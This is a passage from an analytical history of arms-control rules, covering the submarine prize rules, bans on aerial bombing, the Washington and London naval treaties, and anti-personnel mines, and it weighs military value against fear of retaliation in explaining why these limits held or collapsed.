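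The memorandum is unusually direct evidence of how much the forbidden method was thought to add, because Holtzendorff compared it with the lawful one before his government chose between them. But he was arguing for a campaign he had favoured since at least August, so he had a reason to exaggerate the difference. His figures suggest that U-boats obeying the rules could sink two-thirds as much shipping as U-boats ignoring them, but that Britain's total loss would be less than half as large because neutrals would not panic. He also expected sinkings under the rules to decline as Britain armed more ships.

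The campaign began on 1 February 1917 with 105 boats. By the German count, they sank 520,000 tons of shipping in February, 564,000 in March, 860,000 in April, 616,000 in May, 697,000 in June and 556,000 in July. The average was 636,000 tons a month, or 621,000 by British figures. Germany met its target on average over the six months, but Britain did not ask for peace. British leaders were still badly frightened, and *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* quotes a description of the danger of Allied collapse in 1918 as "black and imminent".

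From late April, Britain grouped merchant ships into convoys with armed escorts. U-boats then had far fewer targets to find, and attacking convoys was extremely dangerous. Shipping losses fell to 472,000 tons in August. The United States had declared war on 6 April, and U-boats failed to stop its troops from crossing the Atlantic. Over the whole war, U-boats sank 6,394 ships totalling 11.9 million tons, and Germany lost 229 boats. 1914-1918-online concludes that submarines ensured Germany's defeat by bringing the United States into the war. If so, breaking the rules helped Germany far less than Holtzendorff had promised, and perhaps harmed it.

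### Britain's attempt to abolish submarines

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. Lord Lee, head of the Admiralty, offered to scrap the entire British submarine fleet of 80,000 tons, which he called the largest in the world, if the other powers scrapped theirs, but none agreed. Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* uses American naval papers and the conference record to explain their refusal.

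France argued that a country with few battleships needed submarines to protect its independence. It had about 31,000 tons of them and wanted 90,000. Italy and Japan also described submarines as defensive weapons. The United States had supported abolition at the Paris peace conference three years earlier but had since changed its mind. Captain Schofield of the US Navy still favoured abolition because he thought it would leave the relative strength of the main navies much the same. His colleague Captain Bemis, with the Pacific in mind, thought abolition would be a "criminal mistake". Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, wrote that submarines would be most valuable against the two island empires, Britain and Japan.

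Britain relied on imported food and had the most to lose from submarines. In 1927 its director of naval intelligence gave this as a reason for opposing them, according to the Naval Submarine League. Submarines added little to the strongest surface fleet but a great deal to weaker navies. As in the simple game, their low value to one side did not help a ban, because the other sides valued them more.

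The argument became bitter when Lee quoted an article by a French officer, Captain Castex, who had written that Germany was justified in waging unrestricted submarine warfare and that submarines could finally overthrow British naval power. Admiral de Bon disowned the article on behalf of the French navy. France still refused to accept fewer than 90,000 tons, and Britain in turn refused any limit on the ships it might need to hunt submarines.

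The powers settled for a treaty on how navies could use submarines. In the U.S. State Department's *Unperfected Treaty No. R–6* (1922), they restated the prize rules and declared that submarines were not exempt under any circumstances. Anyone who broke the rules, even under orders, could be tried as if for piracy. In Article IV they recognised that navies could not in practice use submarines to destroy trade without breaking these rules, so they banned that use completely. The treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it.

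The American admirals William Pratt and William Sims had little faith in the treaty even when it was new, long before its rules failed in the Second World War. Pratt compared it to Prohibition and wrote that it "is made to be broken". Sims thought any nation threatened with defeat would use submarines to save itself, whatever the public thought.

The same treaty also banned poison gas, and neither ban required the five governments to give up any weapons. Three years later, diplomats revived the gas ban in the Geneva Protocol but not the ban on submarine attacks on trade. Stigma alone does not explain the difference. Douglas writes that public opinion was overwhelmingly hostile to submarines in 1918, but that by 1921 their practical uses had "all but smothered" the indignation.

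### The rules of 1930 and 1936

Britain tried again at the London naval conference of 1930, this time with American support. The American delegation said submarines had "revolted the conscience of the world", according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025). It also objected that submarines cost more per ton than any surface ship, according to the Comms Museum's summary of the delegations' positions.

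Efforts to abolish submarines failed again, and the delegates instead agreed on Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty. It forbids warships, including submarines, from sinking a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists a search. Under the text quoted in *Submarine and Place of Safety*, lifeboats count as safe only if land or another vessel is near enough to protect the people in them in the existing weather.

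The new rule was weaker than the 1922 treaty because it omitted the outright ban on using submarines against trade. It also omitted the punishment for piracy, as a defence lawyer argued in a postwar trial whose transcript is held by Harvard Law School. The powers kept the prize rules, although they had admitted in 1922 that submarines could not follow them when attacking trade.

Unlike the limits on naval tonnage, Article 22 had no expiry date. The five powers confirmed it in a protocol in November 1936, and Germany accepted it the same month. lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), a Swedish copy of a Red Cross database entry, lists 53 parties and describes the protocol as still in force.

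### How the submarine rules collapsed

German U-boat crews had trained under a prize ordinance that matched the London rules, according to the defence evidence summarised in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*. In its judgment on Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats and later the whole German navy, the Nuremberg tribunal traced how his orders moved away from those rules. The French history site PHDN reproduces the judgment.

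At first Dönitz allowed attacks on merchant ships that sailed in convoy, refused to stop or used their radios when they saw a submarine. On 21 September 1939 the navy extended this to any ship, even a neutral one, sailing without lights at night in the English Channel. On 17 October Dönitz ordered U-boats to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning. In January 1940 the navy allowed attacks on all ships in parts of the Bristol Channel and the North Sea, and then in any waters near enemy coasts where it could pretend that a mine had sunk them. It made exceptions for American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships.

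The pretence and the exceptions show that German leaders still expected harmful consequences from breaking the rule. As in 1915, they feared the reaction of powerful neutrals more than British retaliation against German shipping.

Britain had also made the rule harder to follow. The Admiralty armed merchant ships, ordered them to report the positions of submarines and, by October 1939, told them to ram U-boats if possible. For this reason, the tribunal did not convict Dönitz over his attacks on armed British ships. But it found that he had broken the protocol by having neutral ships sunk in declared zones and by ordering crews not to rescue survivors. His lawyers said aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges answered that a commander who could not rescue the crew should let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope".

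The United States abandoned the rule within hours of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, when Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. Only eleven years earlier, American diplomats had asked for the abolition of submarines. But Japan, like Britain, depended on imports by sea, and American submarines were very effective at cutting them off. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study of the air war, attributed more than half of Japan's merchant shipping losses to submarines.

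Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, confirmed in written answers to the tribunal that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war. Britain had also announced in May 1940 that it would sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The tribunal therefore did not base any of Dönitz's ten-year sentence on his breaches of submarine law, according to the judgment on PHDN.

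Germany in 1917 and the United States in the 1940s both expected unrestricted submarine warfare to be of high value when they broke the rules against it. Its value proved low for Germany and high for the United States. Neither government had much reason to fear retaliation in kind, because Germany had little merchant shipping left to lose and Japan used its submarines mainly against warships.

The Lieber Institute's survey, published in early 2025, found no new treaty on submarine warfare since the 1930s and only three submarine attacks since 1945 that could serve as precedents, all of them on warships. This record therefore does not show whether navies would obey Article 22 in a large war. A paper on the Naval Submarine League site argues that American submarines could lawfully attack Chinese merchant ships in a war over Taiwan, but acknowledges that this depends on an expansive view of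 customary law.

### The balloon ban

The first rule on aerial bombing, adopted at the Hague conference of 1899, banned outright the dropping of projectiles and explosives from balloons, a method that barely worked at the time. Some delegates wanted a permanent ban, but Captain William Crozier, the American who had supported Britain over the dum-dum bullet, persuaded the conference to limit it to five years. He thought accurate bombing from steerable balloons might one day shorten wars and spare lives. States that accepted the ban gave up almost nothing, and the time limit let them reconsider once balloons improved.

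By the second Hague conference in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress with airships and aeroplanes and no longer wanted the ban. Britain had refused to join the ban in 1899, when Lord Wolseley, the head of the British army, urged the armed forces to explore bombing from balloons. But by 1907 the government feared that aircraft would threaten Britain's naval supremacy, so it supported renewal.

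The conference renewed the declaration, this time until the end of a third peace conference, which never took place, so the declaration never formally expired. But France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not join, and it applied only in wars among its parties. Aircraft had become more useful militarily while the ban stayed much the same, and most of the leading powers left it before any war had tested it.

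The 1907 conference also changed the rules of land warfare to forbid bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", which covered attacks from the air. This worked for an army, which could march into an undefended town, but a bomber crew could not occupy anything. The rule also did not make clear whether a city far behind the front became defended because it had anti-aircraft guns or an arms factory.

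In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane, on Ottoman positions in Libya. All the major powers bombed enemy cities in the First World War, and German raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain. But governments still felt they had to justify such attacks. When French aircraft bombed German factories in 1915, France explained that the factories were making poison gas.

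### Air rules that states never ratified

In 1922 and 1923 the commission of jurists that allowed explosive bullets in air combat also drafted rules on bombing. Its draft prohibited bombing meant to terrorise civilians and limited attacks to military targets such as troops, depots, arms factories and military transport. A crew had to abstain if it could not attack such a target without bombing civilians indiscriminately. The 1922 treaty had likewise forbidden submarines to make any attack that could not follow the rules. No government ratified the draft, but the League of Nations invoked it when condemning the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s.

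Many politicians and officers believed that bombing could decide a war by itself. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". British planners based their casualty forecasts on the raids of the First World War, and by 1937 they expected as many as 600,000 deaths in the first two months of a war with Germany. German air attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in all of the Second World War.

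Such forecasts raised both the value of bombing and the fear of it, so v and h in the simple game increased together. Governments wanted bombers for themselves as much as they wanted to take them away from others. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932–34, President Herbert Hoover proposed abolishing all bombers. Other governments objected that a ban on military aircraft would not protect them, because a country could turn its airliners into bombers.

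A British draft of 1933 proposed banning all bombing except for "police purposes in certain outlying regions". Britain was using aircraft to put down revolts in Iraq and on India's north-western frontier, where bombing was cheap and nobody could retaliate. As with the dum-dum, Britain wanted to keep the weapon for its colonial wars. Germany left the conference in October 1933, and the talks ended without an agreement.

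### How restraint ended in 1940

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, Franklin Roosevelt asked the European powers to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided their opponents did the same. Britain, France, Germany and Poland accepted. But German aircraft were already bombing Polish towns, and later that month they bombed Warsaw heavily, which Germany justified by saying the city was defended.

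Poland could not answer with similar raids on German cities, but Britain could, and restraint between Britain and Germany mostly held for eight months. British crews attacked German warships at sea but avoided those in dock, to spare people on shore, and they dropped leaflets over German cities. Germany behaved differently towards an enemy that could strike back, which supports the retaliation account.

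Restraint broke down during the German offensive in the west. On 10 May 1940 German crews lost their way and bombed the German city of Freiburg, killing 57 people, and their government blamed the Allies. Four days later German aircraft destroyed the centre of Rotterdam while the two sides were negotiating the city's surrender. They killed about 900 people, but early Allied reports put the number at 30,000. On 15 May the British government allowed its bombers to attack industry in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. The attack on Rotterdam probably influenced this decision, but Germany was also defeating the Allied armies in France, so the expected military value of bombing had risen sharply.

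On the night of 24 August, German crews bombed central London, apparently through a navigation error. Britain raided Berlin the next night, and on 7 September Germany began its mass raids on London. In December, British bombers deliberately attacked the centre of Mannheim. Each side could mistake the other's error for policy, a problem that arises in Morrow's model when governments cannot tell who ordered a violation.

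### How accurate the bombing was

British crews flew mostly at night and reported that they were hitting their targets in Germany. In August 1941 the civil servant David Butt checked these claims against more than 600 photographs that bombers had taken on raids that June and July. Of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked the target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. Over the hazy Ruhr the figure was one in ten. A circle with a five-mile radius covers almost 80 square miles, so even aircraft within it could have missed the target by miles. About a third of the crews sent out had not claimed to reach the target, and when they are included, only about one aircraft in five came within five miles.

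The Butt Report supports the idea that governments act on a weapon's perceived military value. In May 1940 the British cabinet had lifted its restrictions on bombing to allow attacks on factories and railways, which bomber crews could seldom hit.

Britain kept bombing despite the report. In February 1942 the Air Ministry told its bomber force to focus on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Crews could often find a city even when they could not find a factory. This seems to be a problem for the utility account, because on that account evidence that a weapon performs poorly should make governments more willing to accept limits on it.

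Marginal value explains the result better. Butt had shown that the lawful alternative, night attacks on particular factories, achieved almost nothing. The British army had been driven out of France, and Britain had few other ways to attack Germany itself. Bombing whole cities therefore seemed to offer a greater advantage over the best lawful option than it had before. Holtzendorff had reasoned similarly when he expected submarines that obeyed the prize rules to sink fewer ships as Britain armed its merchant fleet.

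American bombers in Europe flew mainly by day and aimed at particular targets. The Strategic Bombing Survey found that only about 20 per cent of the bombs aimed at such targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. It also found that German arms production kept rising until mid-1944. Heavy bombing lowered German morale, but people kept working as long as they had the means. But the survey judged Allied air power decisive in western Europe, above all because attacks on oil and transport crippled the German army. Some economic historians credit the 1943 raids on the Ruhr with stopping the growth of arms production for months.

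Bombing therefore had considerable value by the end of the war, but most of that value came from attacks on particular industries, which the 1923 draft would have allowed in principle. Raids on city centres, which the draft prohibited, achieved much less than the theorists of the 1930s had predicted.

States eventually accepted a stricter rule in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which prohibits attacks on civilians and forbids armed forces to treat a whole city as a single target. By then the United States had guided bombs that let a few aircraft hit a bridge, and a state with such weapons had less to gain from bombing a whole city. The timing fits the utility account, though the memory of the war and the development of nuclear weapons had also changed how governments thought about bombing.

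### Unclear lines or military value

Another explanation for both failures is that states had written unclear rules on how the weapons could be used. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states held back at first but could not keep to the limits once they faced the practical difficulties of using submarines and aircraft in war. The German orders of 1939 fit this account, since the navy moved in steps from attacking ships in convoy to attacking ships with radios and then all enemy ships. The bombing campaigns also spread gradually, from warships to industry to city centres. The same governments kept to the simpler rule of "no gas" throughout their war with each other.

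This explanation works better for bombing than for submarines. A bomb aimed at a factory may kill hundreds of people living next to it, and observers on the ground cannot tell what the crew was aiming at. The submarine protocol was mostly clear, and the Nuremberg judges called it "explicit". Only the status of armed merchant ships was seriously open to argument. Germany in 1917 and the United States in 1941 both gave up the rule deliberately because they wanted to do what it forbade.

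Outright bans did no better when the weapon was valuable. The balloon ban was clear, but several powers refused to renew it once aircraft looked useful. Britain proposed a ban on submarines, but the other powers rejected it because they valued the weapon. The rule on submarine use that followed was therefore weak partly because submarines were militarily valuable.

Practical difficulty and military value are also hard to separate. As the judges pointed out, a submarine captain could always comply by letting the ship go. Compliance was difficult only because it meant giving up most of the submarine's usefulness. For bomber crews the practical difficulty was greater, because cloud or poor navigation could make them break the rule by accident.

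The table gives a verdict on each of the rules under the headings used for the other weapons.

| Rule | Military value | Substitute | Fear of retaliation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize rules for submarines, 1914–18 | Germany expected victory in 1917, but breaking the rules helped to defeat it | Lawful attacks, less than half as effective on German figures | Little from Britain, strong from the United States until 1917 | Broken in 1915 and 1916, then abandoned in 1917 |
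| Submarine rules of 1930 and 1936 | High for Germany and the United States | Poor against armed ships and convoys | Weak in kind | Collapsed within months in 1939 and in one day in 1941 |
| Ban on bombing from balloons, 1899 and 1907 | Almost none in 1899, rising by 1907 | Artillery | Little sign of it | Major powers refused to renew it |
| Limits on bombing cities, 1939–45 | Believed to be decisive, much lower in practice | Attacks on particular factories, nearly useless at night in 1941 | Strong between Britain and Germany until May 1940 | Collapsed in 1940 |

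Military value almost fully explains the submarine rules. It explains bombing less well, because Britain and Germany avoided attacking each other's cities for eight months even though both governments thought bombers might decide the war. Fear of retaliation explains this restraint better than low military value does. But the restraint depended on each side believing that the other was still holding back, and inaccurate bombing made that hard to keep believing.

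## Limits on naval tonnage between the wars

At the Washington conference of 1921–22, five governments failed to abolish the submarine but agreed to limit their battleships. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) calls such ships the "ultimate symbols of military power" of their day. The Washington Naval Treaty capped the quantity of battleships but did not prohibit them, and every party kept a fleet. But the limits lasted about fourteen years, which is hard to explain if governments restrict only weapons they can do without.

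### What the 1922 treaty limited

The treaty dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. It set separate limits on each navy's total tonnage of capital ships and of aircraft carriers. The figures below come from the text in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The last column gives the number of capital ships each country could keep once Britain and the United States had finished the few new ones the treaty allowed them.

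| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 20 |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 18 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 10 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 10 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 10 |

The treaty listed by name the ships each navy could keep, and Britain, Japan and the United States had to dispose of the rest, finished or not. They had six months to remove the guns, ammunition and other fighting equipment and eighteen months to sink the ships, break them up or turn them into targets. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) gives a total of more than 1.6 million tons to be scrapped. If that is right, the five navies gave up nearly as much as the 1.8 million tons they kept.

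No government could start a new capital ship until November 1931, apart from two British ships and a few French and Italian ones. After this ten-year pause, a navy could replace a ship once it was twenty years old. The replacement could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

Some of these terms came from bargaining over individual ships. Japan agreed to scrap more old ships so that it could keep its new battleship *Mutsu*. The United States then finished two similar ships that were already more than 90 per cent complete. Britain had no battleships under construction, so it received permission to build two, according to Naval Gazing (2018).

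Britain, Japan and the United States also agreed not to build new bases or strengthen existing ones on many of their Pacific islands. The ban covered the American bases in the Philippines and Guam, the British base at Hong Kong, and the Japanese bases on Formosa (now Taiwan) and several island chains. Hawaii was exempt, and so was Singapore, which lay west of the treaty's boundary for British possessions.

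This freeze made Japan's smaller share easier to accept. An American fleet that crossed the Pacific to fight Japan would have had no well-equipped base nearby, so 60 per cent of the American tonnage gave Japan more protection than the ratio alone would have given. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, also saw that the limits would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Hone (1979), in *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy*, says the limits were meant to give each country just enough ships to defend itself, while making victory too uncertain for any country to risk war.

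### How the rivalry moved into cruisers

The treaty limited the size of smaller warships but not their number. A cruiser could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns. According to Naval Gazing, the conference dropped the idea of limiting the total tonnage of smaller ships because Britain wanted 70 cruisers.

Navies therefore competed in building cruisers close to the 10,000-ton limit. To fit large guns and powerful engines within it, some designers saved weight on armour. Two early French ships, the *Duquesne* and the *Tourville*, were almost unprotected, as Weapons and Warfare notes.

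The limits also left room for aircraft carriers. Each party could convert two capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons instead of scrapping them, and a U.S. Navy history page suggests that this encouraged conversions. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. The delegates in 1922 classed existing carriers as experimental, but carriers proved more important than battleships in the Pacific war.

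In 1927 governments met at Geneva to extend the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The talks failed and caused a serious rift between Britain and the United States. *War at the Peace Table* (Lisio, 2014) describes the rift as the climax of years of clashes between the two countries' leaders. Neither country was a likely enemy of the other, so their quarrel shows that even friendly governments can struggle to agree on limits when they need different kinds of ship.

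### The London Treaty of 1930

The London conference of 1930 succeeded mainly because the governments were determined not to repeat the failure at Geneva and the world economic slump had strained their budgets, according to Naval Gazing (2019). The parties extended the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936. Britain agreed to remove five more capital ships from service, the United States three and Japan one, which left them with 15, 15 and 9.

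Britain, Japan and the United States then also capped the tonnage of their smaller warships. The table shows the limits in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, with Japan's limit as a share of the American one in the last column. Cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches counted as heavy, and the rest as light.

| Type of ship | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan's share of US tonnage |
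|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Splitting cruisers into two types settled the dispute between Britain and the United States, because the Americans could have more heavy cruisers and the British more light ones. Japan also got better terms than in 1922. The United States promised not to complete its last three heavy cruisers before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. Japan's heavy cruisers amounted to 72 per cent of the tonnage of the 15 that the United States planned to have by 1935.

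France and Italy did not accept limits on smaller ships. If their shipbuilding worried Britain, Britain could invoke Article 21, the escalator clause, to exceed its own limits. The United States and Japan could then raise their limits in proportion. The clause made the treaty safer to sign, but it also meant a French programme aimed at Italy could in principle lead to more Japanese and American ships in the Pacific.

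### Cheating on weight

A navy could more easily build a battleship heavier than it claimed than hide an extra one. The treaties measured standard displacement, the weight of a ship fully crewed and armed but without fuel. Governments had to tell each other a ship's length, width and draught (how deep it sits in the water), and from these a naval engineer could estimate its weight. But draught depends on what the ship is carrying, and neither treaty provided for inspectors, so outsiders had to trust the draught the owner reported.

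All the navies bent the rules to some degree, according to Baird Maritime's *BOOK REVIEW* of a history by Robert Stern. Italy declared its *Littorio*-class battleships at 35,000 tons, but they weighed more than 40,000. Accusing a country of cheating would have affected relations well beyond naval matters, and the evidence was never solid enough to support an accusation. The democracies preferred to protect themselves with escalator clauses, according to Navy General Board, an enthusiasts' site.

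This kind of cheating weakened the limits without ending them. Five thousand extra tons made a battleship tougher or faster but did not give a navy more battleships. Outsiders could check the number of ships but not their size, and the limits on numbers held better.

### Japan gives notice

The Washington Treaty was due to run until the end of 1936 and then continue unless a party had given two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending it in 1936. Its ambassador, Hirosi Saito, handed over a short explanation, published as *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, which said that Japan wanted to end the system of ratios and to abolish "aggressive war vessels" or limit them as far as possible. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. Saito added that Japan had no intention of enlarging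 its navy.

Japanese naval officers had been divided over the ratio since the 1920s. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* describes a Treaty Faction, which thought that 60 per cent was the best Japan could get and that Japan would lose an arms race, and a Fleet Faction, which wanted to leave the treaties and build more ships. Many officers believed that Japan needed at least 70 per cent of the American tonnage in capital ships to win a war with the United States. The London Treaty gave Japan almost exactly that share in smaller warships but left the battleship ratio unchanged. The Fleet Faction eventually won.

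American officials regretted the decision but did not call it a breach. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. A U.S. State Department telegram about a draft of his statement advised against blaming Japan for something it had a legal right to do. In the writer's view, Japan had acted illegally by violating the Nine-Power Treaty. That treaty, also agreed at the Washington conference, set out principles for dealing with China. Japan had occupied Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in 1931.

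In January 1936 Japan withdrew from the second London naval conference. American and British leaders were confident they could win an arms race, and the *Los Angeles Times* wrote, "So now for a naval race!" The U.S. Naval Institute, which recounts this reaction, cites historian Stephen Pelz's view that the failed conference began the race that ended at Pearl Harbor.

### The treaty of 1936 and the end of the limits

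In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a third treaty without Japan and Italy. It had no limits on total tonnage, so each country could build as many large ships as it liked. The treaty kept the 35,000-ton limit for a single battleship and reduced the largest permitted gun from 16 inches to 14 (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). Each government also had to announce its building programme every year and give the details of a new ship at least four months before starting work on it.

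The treaty included several escape clauses. The gun limit would return to 16 inches unless Japan and Italy accepted 14 inches by April 1937. A party at war could suspend any of its obligations. If a country outside the treaty built a ship above the limits, the parties could exceed them too, after three months of consultation.

The three governments needed these escape clauses almost at once. A list of exhibits from the Tokyo war crimes trial, held by Cultural Japan, records that Japan rejected the 14-inch limit on guns on 27 March 1937, five days before the deadline. It also records that the three governments asked Japan for its building plans on 5 February 1938, and that Japan refused to reveal them a week later. Japan had begun work in 1937 on the *Yamato*, which had 18-inch guns and weighed nearly twice the old limit.

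In 1938 the parties raised their own limit to 45,000 tons, according to the encyclopedia entry *Second London Naval Treaty*. In late August 1939 the British Admiralty concluded that almost none of the rules were worth keeping in a war with Germany. Britain formally renounced the naval treaties the following month.

### What held the limits up

Governments accepted the limits partly to save money. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the 1922 treaty was meant to prevent an expensive arms race and had nothing to do with cruelty or civilian casualties. *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, in The National Interest, reports that Japanese delegates told the conference they wanted to escape a burden of defence that "stifles our industry". The slump made saving money more urgent in 1930. But an arms race was no cheaper in 1934, when Japan decided to leave, so cost better explains why governments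 signed than how long they stayed.

Warships were also easy to count, as Coe and Vaynman stress. American naval attachés in Tokyo could follow the Japanese navy largely through newspapers and its own professional journals, according to CIMSEC. But warships were still easy to count when the limits ended.

The treaties also needed only a few parties, but even so, only three of the five accepted the limits on smaller ships. Britain had to watch Japan in the Pacific and France and Italy in the Mediterranean, so a single ratio could not suit all its rivalries.

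The political terms changed most between 1922 and 1934. At Washington the governments agreed on ships, bases and China together, and ended the Anglo-Japanese alliance, which had worried the United States. Goldman (1994), in *Sunken Treaties*, distinguishes arms control that combines weapons limits with settling the political conflict from arms control that covers only technical limits. The Washington treaties followed the first strategy. The Geneva talks of 1927 and the treaty of 1936 were closer to the second, and they achieved much less.

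The order of events also supports a political explanation. Japan broke with the settlement on China in 1931 and renounced the naval limits three years later. But the Fleet Faction had opposed the ratio well before the occupation of Manchuria, so resentment of the limits themselves probably contributed.

Historians disagree about whether the treaties were worth having. American critics blame them for leaving the United States unprepared for the Second World War, and Arms Control Wonk (2012) notes that opponents of nuclear arms control later used the same argument. John Jordan does not think the Washington treaty was disastrous for any of the parties, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of his *Warships After Washington*. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1991) treats the naval treaties as an example of mutual benefit, though it was written to argue for new limits on the American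 and Soviet navies.

The treaties only set a maximum, and the American public was reluctant to pay for ships with or without them, which weakens the charge that the treaties left the United States unprepared. Arms Control Wonk describes Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, as constrained by isolationism and opposition to naval spending, and adds that the United States reacted sluggishly even after Japan gave notice of its withdrawal. *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (Kaufman 1990) treats the naval conferences as the first extended American effort to limit arms. Domestic politics helped make that effort possible, so it is hard to say what the United States would have built without the treaties. The critics have a stronger point about the freeze on Pacific bases, because the United States could not quickly rebuild what it gave up there.

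The case cannot show how much each support mattered, because all of them were present in 1922. *Factors Affecting Arms Control, 1919-39*, the final volume of a study of the period's agreements, warns that generalizing from such varied cases is risky.

### Battleships under the four headings

The table gives the verdict on each limit under the headings used for the other weapons.

| Limit | Military value | Substitute | Fear of retaliation | Outcome |
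|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of capital ships, 1922–36 | Very high in naval opinion | Cruisers and carriers, in part | Strong, since rivals would match any extra ship | Held on numbers until Japan left lawfully |
| Size of capital ships and guns, 1922–39 | High | Few | Weak while cheating stayed hidden | Evaded, then loosened in 1938 and abandoned in 1939 |
| Smaller warships of three powers, 1930–36 | High, above all for protecting trade | Few | Written into the escalator clause | Ended with the treaty in 1936 |

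Fear of a matching programme explains the years of restraint better than low military value does. A simple utility account would not have predicted the first row. Its defenders can reply that a quantity limit takes away only the next ship, which was worth little if a rival built one too, and Katō seems to have reasoned this way. But this reply counts the rival's response as part of the weapon's value, and the retaliation account relies on that same response. A battleship also took years to build, in plain sight, so a government that broke the limit would have gained only a short lead before its rivals caught up.

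Military value better explains why the limits ended. Once Japan planned to expand in China against American opposition, a larger fleet became more valuable to it, and it stopped accepting the tonnage ratio. Substitutes mattered less than they did for bullets and lasers. Navies could still build cruisers and carriers, but few admirals in 1922 thought these could replace the battleship.

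## Anti-personnel mines before and after the war in Ukraine

Japan left the naval limits after its plans in China had made a larger fleet more useful to it, but so much else changed in those years that the effect of military value is hard to isolate. Anti-personnel mines allow a clearer comparison. The text of the Mine Ban Treaty, also known as the Ottawa Convention, has not changed since 1997, and for more than twenty years few of its members expected to need the mines they had given up. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 persuaded a handful of members that they might need them, while the rest had no new reason to think so.

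The comparison is imperfect because the governments that came to value mines more were also rethinking the rest of their defence policy, and several of them decided together.

### What anti-personnel mines add to a minefield

An anti-personnel mine contains 10 to 250 grammes of explosive and goes off under a weight of 5 to 50 kilograms, so a footstep is enough. An anti-tank mine contains 2 to 9 kilograms and usually needs a weight of 100 to 300 kilograms. A soldier can therefore walk across most anti-tank mines, and an engineer can dig them up by hand. Armies scatter anti-personnel mines among them to prevent this.

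The Ottawa Convention still allows anti-tank mines and Claymores, which throw metal fragments in one direction when a soldier sets them off. The marginal value of an anti-personnel mine is therefore what it adds to a belt of anti-tank mines, barbed wire and guns.

Mines seldom stop an attack by themselves. *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001), a National Research Council report advising the US government, describes them as a way of slowing or diverting attackers so that other weapons can hit them. Mines also let a commander hold a quiet part of the front with fewer soldiers and concentrate the rest elsewhere. An army short of soldiers should therefore value them more than one with plenty.

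### The Red Cross study of 1996

In January 1994 the ICRC invited military experts from many governments to discuss mines. They agreed unanimously that mines were a legitimate weapon and that they knew of no viable alternative. The next month the ICRC called for a total ban on anti-personnel mines. When states met in 1995 to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, most resisted even strict limits, usually because their defence ministries insisted on keeping mines, though few offered any evidence that they worked.

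The ICRC then commissioned a study from Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance. In the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996), Blagden reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940, relying on published sources, his own observations and the experience of other officers. He found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome, and concluded that at best they had marginal tactical value under demanding conditions.

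Iraq laid an estimated 9 million mines to defend Kuwait in 1991. American planners expected one division to need 18 hours to break through, but it took two hours. Most of the attackers went round the minefields. In Korea and in the Iran–Iraq war, large infantry forces walked through the mines and accepted the casualties. One South African specialist estimated that an infiltrator had about a 10 per cent chance of stepping on a mine in an ordinary minefield.

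Blagden also described the drawbacks for the army that lays the mines. Its engineers have to mark, watch and repair the minefield, its own soldiers sometimes walk into it, and it may block their advance. He suggested fences, sensors and direct fire as substitutes. South Africa had guarded a border with sensors linked to fragmentation weapons. When something set off a sensor, a soldier in an armoured post checked what it was before firing.

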